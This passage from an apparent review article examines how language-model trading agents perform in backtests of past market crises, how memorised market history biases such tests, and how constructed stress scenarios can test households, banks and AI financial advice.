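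In backtests on five large companies from 2010 to 2020, the FinCAD correction cut the returns of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, by 45% on average. For Nvidia, a $100,000 investment grew to $237,000 with the correction, compared with about $1.09 million without it. The correction made little difference in 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Results for another model, Phi-4, fell by 19% in the earlier period and did not change in 2025.

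Li, Wang and Ma also ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio before and after the cutoff. Removing the effect of memory from the backtest should bring its ranking closer to the ranking after the cutoff. FinCAD raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.85, while masking lowered it to 0.55 and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.48. FinCAD's result is encouraging, but the ranking after the cutoff is based on one year, so much of that ranking is luck.

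No one can check how much of what FinCAD removes is memory. In the example above, the two-point lead for "buy" might have come entirely from a sound reading of the data, and FinCAD would still have reduced it because the model's memory also favored "buy". The researchers say that the method removes memory only partly. FinCAD can also damage other abilities. One model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 21 percentage points, though most models lost little overall.

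The method needs a model's internal scores, which companies that sell chatbots may not provide. Li, Wang and Ma tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They report one result per stock for all of 2010 to 2020, so it is unclear whether the correction works as well in a falling market as in a rising one.

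## Language models replayed through past market crises

Three recent benchmarks have language models invest simulated money through past crises and compare the results with those of simple investment rules. In all three, the models show no reliable skill at choosing investments, so most of what an investor gains or loses depends on how much risk the model takes and when. The results seem to conflict on whether the models take too much or too little risk in a falling market.

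### Six models in a rally, a bear market and a crash

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses the newest benchmark, rta-bench-1, to test six models from four companies in 91 runs. The runs cover the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026.

Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks, without borrowing. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, recent headlines and the state of its account. The prompt also describes the market as risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off. The agent replies with orders, and the simulator fills them at the next day's opening prices and deducts trading costs. Uninvested cash earns the interest rate on short-term government debt.

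Wang ran each period with and without real names. In a blind run, codes replace the company names, day numbers replace the dates, and every price starts at 100. The table gives the average return of each model's blind runs, with market exposure (beta) in brackets. The trend-following rule buys and sells according to moving averages of each stock's price.

| Model or rule | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
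|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2% (0.59) | −5.3% (0.58) | +16.9% (0.50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | +8.1% (0.59) | +0.4% (0.55) | +25.4% (0.34) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | +2.4% (0.23) | +1.4% (0.01) | +7.4% (0.23) |
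| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | −0.6% (0.19) | −1.6% (0.25) | +10.6% (0.19) |
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models did better than the index fund in 2022, when they had an average of only 44% of their money in stocks. A portfolio that is less than half invested loses less in any falling market, so this result is weak evidence of good crisis management. Haiku 5.5, one of the two models that made money, made four trades all year. The same caution hurt the models' returns in 2026, when every model earned less than the index fund.

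Survivorship bias also affects the 2020 returns. The 56 stocks are today's large companies, so the list favours firms that did well after 2020. This explains why holding all of them returned 40.1% while the index fund returned 17.2%.

### Selling near the low and returning late

In 2020 the market fell by a third in 23 trading days, so an agent that decides every fifth day had four or five chances to act. The agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the peak on 19 February and 14% at the low on 23 March. At the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had only 42% in stocks.

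Selling limited the loss while the market fell. Wang looked more closely at GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that they lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, about half of the index fund's 33.7%. Selling hurt the agents later, when they held too little stock to benefit from the recovery.

The agents kept an average of 49% of their money in stocks over 2020. By a rough calculation, an investor who had kept 49% in an equal mix of the 56 stocks all year would have made about 20%, while the 16 blind runs averaged 8.8%. For 2022, the same calculation gives a loss of about 5.5% before interest on the cash, and the agents lost 4.0%. The choice of stocks may explain some of the gap in 2020, but the agents' timing seems to have done little harm in a slow decline and a lot of harm in a fast crash with a fast recovery.

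Luna and Gemini still sold when Wang removed all headlines from the prompt. They went from 95% in stocks at the peak to 8% at the low, compared with 90% and 11% with the news. They must therefore have reacted to falling prices, the market indicators or the "risk-off" label rather than to the headlines.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment with short selling, which is betting that a stock will fall. Three models traded a list of nine stocks and index funds. Being allowed to sell short raised their returns by 9.0 percentage points in 2022 but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, because the models placed their bets after the crash. The stocks they bet against then beat the index fund by 2.2% over the next five trading days.

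Language models' training data presumably includes a lot of advice against selling after a crash, but these agents did not stay invested. Their prompt told them only to manage a portfolio and gave no goal or time horizon, so the same model might give different advice to a person saving for retirement.

### Luck, skill and misdated headlines

Wang split each run's return into exposure to four factors (the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners) and alpha, the part those factors don't explain. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any single run. A year of returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an alpha would have to reach about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, a more precise estimate, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' decisions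 therefore probably added nothing beyond their exposures and may have reduced returns. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return.

The individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th expected from luck alone. The stocks the agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days.

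Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better. Luna's six blind runs in 2020 ranged from −7.6% to +6.1%. The three Claude models had only one blind run per period, so Sonnet's 25.4% in 2020 deserves little weight.

Wang also measured how much a backtest gains by ignoring the time of day when news was published. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at the 16:00 close. On the 2026 data, Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its actual time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost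 0.07% per trade. Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

The same error did not help the agents themselves, because their orders still went through at the next morning's prices, which already reflected the news. When they saw the evening's headlines early, their returns fell by 1.4 points, a change well within chance, and their maximum drawdown grew by 2.0 points. The profit from misdated news therefore depends mostly on whether the backtest also lets the agent trade at the earlier price.

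Correctly dated news did little to improve returns either. Luna and Gemini earned about as much with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as they did with the right ones. This result covers only the largest US stocks, whose prices adjust to news very quickly.

### Cash rules in the prompt

The agents may be poor at deciding how much stock to hold, but the person who writes the prompt can set a rule for them. Wang tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna on the list of nine stocks and funds, running each rule twice per period. The table shows the average change from the ordinary prompt, in percentage points.

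| Rule in the prompt | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash when the market is uncertain or risk-off | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| At least 30% cash at all times | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| At least 50% cash at all times | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |
| Sell any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| Four risk rules together | −28.1 | −8.0 | −7.5 |

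The first rule lowered the share in stocks in all six pairs of runs. It had about as much effect as all four rules together, which also included the 8% sale rule, a limit of 25% per stock and a preference for stocks trading above their long-term average price. None of the changes in return is distinguishable from zero.

Luna cut its stock share by more than the cash rules required. Even an agent with all its money in stocks would need to cut that share by only 30 percentage points to hold 30% in cash. Luna cut it by 36.7 points on average under the permanent rule, and by 30.3 points under the conditional rule, although the latter applied only in some market conditions. Perhaps the model interpreted the cash minimum as a general instruction to be cautious. The samples are small, but anyone who writes such a rule should check how the model applies it.

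The effect on returns also varied widely between crises, which the average doesn't show. A permanent 30% cash rule raised Luna's return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. The four risk rules had almost the same effect, raising it by 12.6 points in 2022 and lowering it by 25.5 in 2020. An earlier pilot with three models found that the four rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average, while the follow-up with Luna found that they lowered them by 7.5. Neither figure is precise, and the rules can't be relied on to make money. They do reliably reduce risk, but how much return they give up depends on how quickly the market recovers.

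It is also doubtful that adjusting cash holdings to a language model's view of the market works better than holding a fixed amount. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system whose agents set its cash reserve according to their view of the market, and a constant reserve gave a similar return. The system's practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for the index fund, but the account had a larger drawdown. It ran on fixed fallback rules, so its profit is not evidence about the language models.

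### Two trading agents over twenty years

The periods in rta-bench-1 are each about a year long. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the FINSABER framework to test two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. FinMem keeps a layered memory of past events, while FinAgent can use tools and read price charts. Both trade one stock at a time and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold it.

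The researchers first tried to reproduce FinMem's published results for 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. They ran FinMem with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o.

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem, published | FinMem, GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% |
| Netflix | +43.1% | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% |
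| Microsoft | +21.2% | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% |

All eight reproduced returns were lower than the published ones. FinMem still did much better than holding Tesla, but with either model it did worse than holding Netflix or Microsoft. The larger model did better on one stock and worse on three, so these results are not evidence that a larger model helps.

Results over such a short period are also unstable. FinMem's published return on Microsoft was a gain of 23.3% in six months. Li and colleagues compare this with a loss of 22.0% over a period two months longer. The loss comes from a separate test of FinMem in a later paper, so the extra two months may not explain the whole difference.

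Over the longer period, FinMem earned 42.2% a year on Tesla and FinAgent 59.8%, compared with 37.8% for buy and hold. On Netflix, buy and hold earned 23.9%, ahead of FinAgent's 16.8% and FinMem's 12.6%. Tesla and Netflix are famous past winners, so the results are weak evidence about other companies.

For a fairer test, the researchers chose stocks each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange. They used several selection methods, had each agent trade each stock separately, and averaged the results. With five random stocks a year, 91 companies in all, buy and hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. With the stocks that had recently risen most, the ratios were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. FinAgent earned the highest annual return in that second group, 14.0% against 9.9% for buy and hold, but its alpha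 was not statistically significant.

FinMem also traded too much. Its trading commissions were five to nine times as high as FinAgent's, relative to the size of the account.

Li and colleagues then sorted the years by the return of the S&P 500. A year with a gain of at least 20% counts as a bull market, a year with a loss of at least 20% as a bear market, and anything between as sideways. The average Sharpe ratios were as follows:

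| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

In sideways years, buy and hold had a ratio of 0.48 and FinAgent had a small positive one. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall. In bear markets, FinAgent did worse than buy and hold by their own figures, although they write that it halved buy and hold's shortfall.

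The bear-market result probably comes from 2008 alone, the only year from which Li and colleagues show bear-market examples. By Wang's figures, the index fund lost 18.6% in 2022, just short of the bear-market threshold. The index ended 2020 up 17.2%, so that year does not count as a bear market despite its crash. Labelling whole calendar years therefore hides crashes like the one in 2020, the kind of crisis in which the rta-bench-1 agents did worst.

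### A drawdown limit for cautious investors

An investor who cannot afford a large loss may care more about staying within a risk limit than about beating the market. In *PORTBENCH*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) tested whether ten models from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, can do this with a wider choice of investments. The benchmark covers 183 instruments: stocks, bonds, commodities, real estate, cryptocurrency and cash equivalents.

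At each decision date the model rates the outlook for every asset, turns its ratings into buy, hold or sell signals, and proposes portfolio weights. The simulator then carries out the trades and calculates the portfolio's risk. The models went through this process monthly in 2024, a generally good year for markets, and again in three stress periods:

- August 2015 to February 2016, after a fall in Chinese markets
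- February to May 2020, during the pandemic crash
- May to December 2022, when cryptocurrencies collapsed

Each model managed money for a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor. The prompt gave the investor's limits, including a maximum drawdown of 10%, 20% or 35%. A model passed what Zhao and colleagues call the stress gate if it stayed within the drawdown limit in all three stress periods. A model with drawdowns of 6%, 5% and 12% would fail for the conservative investor, however well it did in 2024.

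All ten models passed for the balanced and aggressive investors, but six failed for the conservative investor. Zhao and colleagues attribute every failure to the 2022 period. The table shows the maximum drawdown of three models for the conservative investor.

| Model | 2015–16 | 2020 | 2022 | Stress gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | 8.6% | 3.4% | 9.8% | pass |
| Hunyuan3-Preview (Tencent) | 4.1% | 9.0% | 10.4% | fail |
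| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 6.2% | 5.0% | 12.4% | fail |

The models that failed had stayed within every limit on their holdings. The conservative investor's main limit was a cap on stocks and cryptocurrency combined, which the paper gives as 30% in one place and 40% in another. Under a combined cap, a dollar of crypto counts the same as a dollar of stocks, even though many crypto assets lost 50% to 70% of their value in 2022.

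Suppose stocks fall by 20%, crypto by 60%, and bonds and cash by 3% on average. A portfolio with 30% in stocks and 70% in bonds and cash loses 8.1%. One with 20% in stocks, 10% in crypto and the same 70% in bonds and cash loses 12.1%. Both meet a 30% cap on stocks and crypto combined, but only the first stays within a 10% drawdown limit.

The models probably held crypto because they spread their money over almost everything. In the 2024 runs for the balanced investor, they typically held between 43 and 72 assets, with no more than 8% in any one. They also traded little, on average 18% as much as the best possible portfolio would have required. A portfolio like this will include some crypto unless the model excludes it.

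Whoever wrote the rules could have prevented these failures by capping crypto separately. But the prompt did state the 10% drawdown limit, and six models did not work out that their holdings could break it. In a separate quiz, all ten models scored at least 95% on splitting money between two assets to minimise risk when given the figures. They were much less successful at controlling risk across a whole portfolio.

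The number of failures could easily change in another test, because Qwen3.6-Plus passed and Hunyuan3-Preview failed with drawdowns only about half a percentage point apart. The published results also contain an error for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is listed as failing in the summary but as passing, with a 15.0% drawdown, in the detailed table. Its figures for the conservative and balanced investors are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

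Simple methods did better at either limiting losses or earning returns. The minimum-variance method uses past volatilities and correlations to find the portfolio that should fluctuate least. Its largest drawdown in the stress periods was 4.2%, far smaller than any language model's, but it returned only 2.5% in 2024 and had a Sharpe ratio of −0.60. Putting equal amounts into every asset returned 12.1% in 2024, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.74 and a drawdown of 5.1%.

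The language models matched or fell short of equal weighting in 27 of 30 combinations of model and investor. Only Qwen3.6-Plus, for the balanced investor, both had a higher Sharpe ratio (0.82) and passed every stress gate. Its lead of 0.08 after one year is far too small to rule out luck. Zhao and colleagues point out that language models can adapt a portfolio to a particular investor, which equal weighting cannot. The models varied widely in how much they adapted.

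### Too aggressive or badly timed?

Li and colleagues report that language models take too much risk in falling markets. The agents in Wang's study sold most of their stock during the 2020 crash and held little in 2022. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the Sharpe ratio is a poor measure of how much risk a model takes.

If cash earns the risk-free rate, keeping half the money in cash halves both the excess return and the volatility, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. If a strategy has a lower ratio than buy and hold, the cause must be the timing of its trades or its costs, not holding too much stock.

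The Sharpe ratio in FINSABER can make a cautious agent look worse than buy and hold even when the agent loses far less. FINSABER's formulas give cash no return but subtract a risk-free rate of 3% a year. Suppose a stock loses 40% in a year with a volatility of 40%. Buy and hold has a Sharpe ratio of (−40 − 3)/40, or about −1.1. An agent with 10% of its money in the stock and the rest in cash loses 4% with a volatility of 4%, so its ratio is (−4 − 3)/4, or about −1.8.

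Other FINSABER results suggest that its agents were often cautious. With stocks that had recently risen most, FinMem's average beta was 0.52 and FinAgent's was 0.76. With low-volatility stocks, the averages were 0.20 and 0.35. With random stocks, the agents' maximum drawdowns averaged 24% and 28%, compared with 35% for buy and hold. These averages cover all years, though, so the agents could still have held too much stock in 2008. In one example from that crisis, FinMem had a drawdown of nearly 75% on the machinery maker Deere, while the S&P 500 fell by about 50%. FinMem clearly did not sell in time, but it would be fairer to compare its result with holding Deere.

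The agents also had different tasks. A FINSABER agent follows one company and either holds its stock or doesn't, so it may not be able to tell a general crash from a run of bad days for that company. FINSABER averages the results for separate stocks, but no agent manages them as one portfolio. An rta-bench-1 agent can see 56 stocks falling together and can move part of its portfolio into cash.

The prompts may matter just as much. The rta-bench-1 prompt explicitly labels the market as risk-off when it is, and Luna's response to the conditional cash rule shows that Luna can act on that label. Li and colleagues do not report giving FinMem or FinAgent a similar label, and they ran FinAgent with a setting called "aggressive trader". PortBench includes a trend label for each asset in its market data, but the model has to identify the overall regime itself.

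Newer models may also be more cautious. The long FINSABER tests used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, while most of the models in rta-bench-1 are from late 2025 or 2026. The one older model in rta-bench-1, Llama 3.2 3B, made one to 20 trades per blind run, too few for a useful comparison. Nobody has run the same model in both benchmarks, so the results can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the task and the prompt.

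The most likely explanation is that both sets of agents timed the market badly, and the task and prompt determined whether they stayed in too long or sold too late. Rerunning rta-bench-1 without the risk-off label would directly test part of this explanation.

### Which crises the models could remember

Look-ahead bias is a possible problem in all three benchmarks, because almost every crisis in them happened before the models' training cutoffs.

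| Benchmark | End of training data | Periods the models could remember | Periods after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| rta-bench-1 | December 2023 to June 2026 | 2020 and 2022, for all six models | All of the 2026 period for three models, part of it for three |
| FINSABER | October 2023 | 2004 to October 2023 | The last weeks of 2023 |
| PortBench | Not stated, but the models date from 2026 | 2015–16, 2020 and 2022, and probably 2024 | None known |

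Wang tested this memory by asking models how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25. Sonnet 4.6 also showed strong recall of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, but Llama 3.2 3B showed almost none (0.06).

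Luna does not seem to have used this memory to trade. Its forecasts were no better when Wang included the real company names. In 2022 it lost an average of 9.7% in runs with the names and 3.7% in runs without them, because it held more stock when it had the names. If it had been using its memory of the bear market, it would have held less.

The results for 2020 are harder to interpret. Luna's named runs returned 14.4% on average and its blind runs 0.9%, and the named run did better in all six pairs. Average beta was 0.71 in the named runs and 0.30 in the blind ones, so much of the gain came from greater exposure to a market that ended the year higher. But Luna may also have identified the crash and used training data about the recovery. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned 13.8% in named runs and 13.7% in blind ones.

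Li and colleagues argue that memory of past markets would only have helped their agents, so it cannot explain their poor results. This is reasonable for returns, and it strengthens the finding of no skill in all three benchmarks. The argument is less reassuring about behaviour, because if a model behaves steadily in a replay of 2020 only because its training data included the market's recovery within months, it might not do so in a crash whose outcome is unknown.

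The only market fall after most of these models' training cutoffs was a sell-off in March 2026. Five of the six models in rta-bench-1 had no training data from that month. But the index fund's largest drawdown in the 2026 period was 8.9%, less than half the 20% fall that usually defines a bear market.

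## Stress tests with constructed scenarios

When a language model is tested on the markets of 2020, the outcome may already be in its training data, which isn't possible with a crisis that a researcher has just invented. For decades, banks and their supervisors have tested balance sheets by writing down an adverse scenario and calculating its effects, and the same technique works on a household's savings or a model's advice. A stress test can cover conditions that have never occurred, whereas counting value-at-risk exceptions checks a model only against days that happened.

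### One household, four kinds of test

An example household has $20,000 in savings, half in cash and half in shares. It spends $3,000 a month, including the interest on a $200,000 variable-rate mortgage. If the earner loses their job, benefits bring in $1,600 a month. Savings cover the other $1,400 and last 14.3 months.

A sensitivity test changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. With the job already lost, a three-point rise in the mortgage rate adds $500 a month to spending, so the savings last 10.5 months. A 35% fall in shares, without the rate rise, cuts the savings to $16,500, enough for 11.8 months. Sensitivity tests are easy to run and show which inputs matter most, but a crisis usually changes several inputs at once.

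A historical scenario copies its changes from a real episode, as PortBench did with its three stress periods. A replay of 2007–09 would cut the value of this household's shares by 56.8%. A replay of 2022 would cut it by 25.4% and add about three percentage points to the household's mortgage rate. We know such changes can occur together because they have. But none of the rare regimes since 2000 combined mass layoffs with a sharp rise in rates. The US central bank cut rates in all three recessions, and most people kept their jobs when rates rose in 2022.

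A hypothetical scenario can combine these shocks. If the job loss, the three-point rate rise and the 35% fall in shares happen together, the household has $16,500 and needs $1,900 a month, so its money lasts 8.7 months.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for what would cause it. Suppose the earner needs nine months to find work, so the household fails if its money runs out sooner. With the job loss and the rate rise in place, it needs 9 × $1,900 = $17,100. It can therefore lose $2,900, which is 29% of its shares. For other rate rises, the share fall that leaves exactly nine months of money is

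share fall = 74% − 15% × (rate rise in percentage points)

| Rise in mortgage rate | Share fall that leaves nine months |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 1 point | 59% |
| 2 points | 44% |
| 3 points | 29% |
| 4 points | 14% |

If interest rates stayed the same, share prices would have to fall much further than in 2007–09 to break this household's finances, but after a rate rise of four percentage points, a mediocre year for shares would be enough. The calculation doesn't require a forecast of the next crisis, though somebody still has to judge which of these combinations are plausible enough to prepare for.

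### From a scenario to a bank's losses

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests every year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes the latest "severely adverse" scenario, in which investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks and a global recession follows.

| Variable | Level at the end of 2025 | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
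| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | | fall 58% in three quarters |
| House prices | | fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | | fall 39% |
| Risk-free interest rates | 3.7% (three-month), 4.1% (ten-year) | fall |
| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | 1 point | 5.7 points |

The scenario gives quarterly values for 28 variables, from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2029. The Federal Reserve then feeds these values into its own models, together with data that each bank supplies about its loans. In simplified form, the loss on a loan is

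expected loss = balance × probability of default × share of the balance lost after default

Unemployment mainly affects the probability that borrowers default, and house prices mainly affect how much the lender recovers when they do. Suppose a lender has 10,000 mortgages of $200,000, each on a house worth $250,000, and that selling a repossessed house costs 10% of its price. In a calm year, 1% of borrowers default, and the lender loses nothing because each house brings in $225,000 after costs. In the stress scenario, each house is worth $175,000 and brings in $157,500 after costs, so the lender loses $42,500 per default. If 6% of borrowers default, it loses $25.5 million. With the same defaults but no fall in house prices, it would lose nothing, so a scenario that covers only unemployment is of little use for estimating mortgage losses.

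Other models project the bank's revenue. Losses and revenue determine its capital ratio, which is essentially shareholders' money divided by assets, with riskier assets counting for more. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion and still have enough capital. FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* attributes $625 billion of that to loans and nearly a third of all losses to credit cards. The banks' combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. They would also earn $719 billion before provisions for losses, so the outcome depended on the revenue models about as much as on the loan models.

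The result normally feeds into each bank's capital requirement. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the rule for the part called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of (fall in capital ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5%

If a bank's capital ratio falls by 1.6 points and its dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, the two add up to 2.1%, so the bank's buffer is set at the 2.5% minimum. The 2026 test did not change banks' buffers, because in February the Federal Reserve (2026) froze them until 2027, when it can use models that take account of public comments.

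### Putting the household to an advice model

A tester can describe the same household to a chatbot. The prompt should contain what a worried user would write: the lost job, the savings, the new mortgage payment, the fall in shares, and a question such as whether to sell. It should not name a past crisis, because the model might then recall how that crisis ended.

The tester can check the arithmetic in the answer exactly. A model that reports 14.3 months has ignored both the rate rise and the fall in shares. The advice is harder to score, because nobody knows what shares will do next. One solution is to apply the advice to the household's accounts and calculate how long the money would last under several possible moves in share prices. The table does this for four possible answers, assuming that the next move comes before the household has to sell any shares.

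| Advice after the 35% fall | Shares fall another 20% | Shares stay put | Shares regain their old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 8.0 months | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| Sell all shares | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Move $5,000 of cash into shares | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Cut spending by $400 a month | 10.1 | 11.0 | 13.3 |

The spending cut beats every investment decision in every column, and it is the only one of the four options that gets the household to nine months if shares fall again. The user asked only whether to sell, but an answer limited to that question would miss most of the available help. Scoring advice by its average across the columns ranks buying more shares slightly ahead of changing nothing. Scoring by the worst column reverses that order, and seems the better rule for someone who can't borrow to get through a bad month.

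The table makes the advice to buy look better than it is. With $5,000 in cash, the household must start selling shares in the third month. The market took five months to recover in 2020, which was unusually fast, so even if that recovery were repeated, the household would have to sell some shares before it was complete.

A good answer should also include questions about facts the user left out. In most US states, unemployment benefits normally end after about six months. The household's monthly gap then grows from $1,900 to $3,500, and the money runs out after 7.5 months instead of 8.7. The tester can leave out of the prompt how long benefits last and record whether the answer includes a question about it.

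Paired prompts can show whether the advice responds to the right facts. If the tester changes the three-point rate rise to a three-point cut, the monthly gap shrinks from $1,900 to $900, and the advice should become less urgent. If the tester changes only the user's first name, the advice should stay the same. Each version needs several runs because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary.

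These tests are limited because whoever writes them decides in advance what matters to the household, and a model could score well by always recommending lower spending. Some cases should therefore describe a household for which that advice is wrong, such as one that has already cut everything but rent and food.

### Equations from the same few recessions

A household's cash can be counted, but a lender running a stress test needs an equation to estimate how many borrowers would default at 10% unemployment. Even if the scenario is invented, that equation is based on historical data, which cover very few recessions.

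Suppose a lender's default rate rose from 2% to 6% in 2007–09, while unemployment rose from 5% to 10%. The default rate then rose 0.8 points for each point of unemployment. In 2020 unemployment rose by 11.2 points, but payment holidays and government money kept the lender's default rate at its usual level. The next table shows the result of fitting a straight line through these changes and applying it to the Federal Reserve's scenario, in which unemployment rises by 5.5 points.

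| Recessions used | Extra defaults per point of unemployment | Extra defaults in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–09 only | 0.80 points | 4.4 points |
| 2020 only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.13 points | 0.7 points |

Every row uses the same scenario, but the predicted damage differs by a factor of six between the first row and the last. Leaving out 2020 looks sensible because that year's relief was unusual, but it leaves the lender with an equation based on one recession.

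Some models can fail the test without anyone noticing. The boosted trees in Tan's mortgage study, for example, treat 10% unemployment like 5.6%. A stress test on such a model would show almost no extra damage, which the lender might take as a sign of strength.

A stress test that uses a fixed equation can have the same fault it is supposed to find, because the equation leaves out concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The Federal Reserve is in a better position than most lenders, since it has data from many banks, and in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) it opened its models to public comment. Outside reviewers may find mistakes in the models, but they can't provide data from another recession.

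A reverse test avoids part of the problem. Suppose the lender can absorb five extra percentage points of defaults before its capital runs out. If unemployment rises by 5.5 points, the lender fails if each of those points adds more than 0.91 points of defaults. In 2007–09, the only recession without large-scale relief, the figure was 0.80. The lender still doesn't know what the figure will be in the next recession, but it can tell its board that it would survive this scenario only if the figure were no more than slightly higher than in 2007–09, which is more useful than a single predicted loss.

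### Crises that software generates

People who write scenarios tend to draw on the crises they remember. Software can produce thousands of scenarios and search them for the most damaging ones.

The usual scenario generator is a model fitted to past data on share prices, interest rates, unemployment and other variables, which then produces new combinations of them. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) instead uses a network that builds each scenario step by step and learns to produce it with a probability proportional to a reward. A scenario with a reward of 3 turns up three times as often as one with a reward of 1, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return only the first. This variety is useful in a stress test because a household or bank can fail in several unrelated ways.

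The reward has to measure how plausible a scenario is as well as how much damage it does. Otherwise the highest-scoring scenario is always the one in which every asset becomes worthless and everyone loses their job.

A generator can produce more extreme events than its data contains, such as a deeper fall in a share price than any on record. It can also combine features of past events, such as the speed of the 2020 crash and the rate rises of 2022. It is much less likely to find a new mechanism, because nothing in its data describes one. Language models might do better here, since they have learned from text about other countries and earlier centuries and can write a story about events such as a blocked shipping route and a run on insurers. Somebody then has to turn the story into consistent numbers, which takes a model of the economy. Xu's simulated economy could do that, but only for mechanisms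 its equations include. If one language model writes the scenarios and a closely related one answers them, the second may mishandle the same situations that the first leaves out.

Checking whether generated data are realistic is difficult. A common method is to train a classifier to tell them from real data, and the generated data pass if its AUC is close to 0.5. But suppose 1% of the real data come from crises, and the generator matches everything except the crises, which it never produces. Even a perfect classifier could recognise only that 1%, so its AUC would be 0.505 and the generator would pass, despite being useless for simulating a crisis. Crisis periods therefore have to be checked separately, but there is very little data from them.

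Another method measures how far a scenario lies from ordinary conditions. Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed this for stress tests in 2009, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts each change in standard deviations and adjusts for how the variables usually move together. For two variables with changes z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

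In the household's scenario, shares fall 35% and interest rates rise three percentage points. Suppose each is a change of two standard deviations in a year. If shares and rates usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.3, D² is 11.4, and under a normal distribution a year at least that unusual happens about once in 300 years. If the correlation is −0.3, D² is 6.2 and such a year happens about once in 22 years.

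The plausibility of the scenario therefore depends mostly on the sign of the correlation between share prices and interest rates, which can change between regimes. Shares and rates fall together in a typical recession, but in 2022 shares fell as rates rose. A filter fitted to years when both fell would have rejected a scenario resembling 2022 as implausible.

The most convincing check of a scenario generator is to leave a real crisis out of its training data and see whether it produces anything similar. But there have been few crises to test with, and a generator that produced scenarios like all of them could still miss the next one. Generated scenarios are still a good way to search for weak points in AI advice, but how often a scenario appears shouldn't be read as its probability.

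### What bank supervisors ask for

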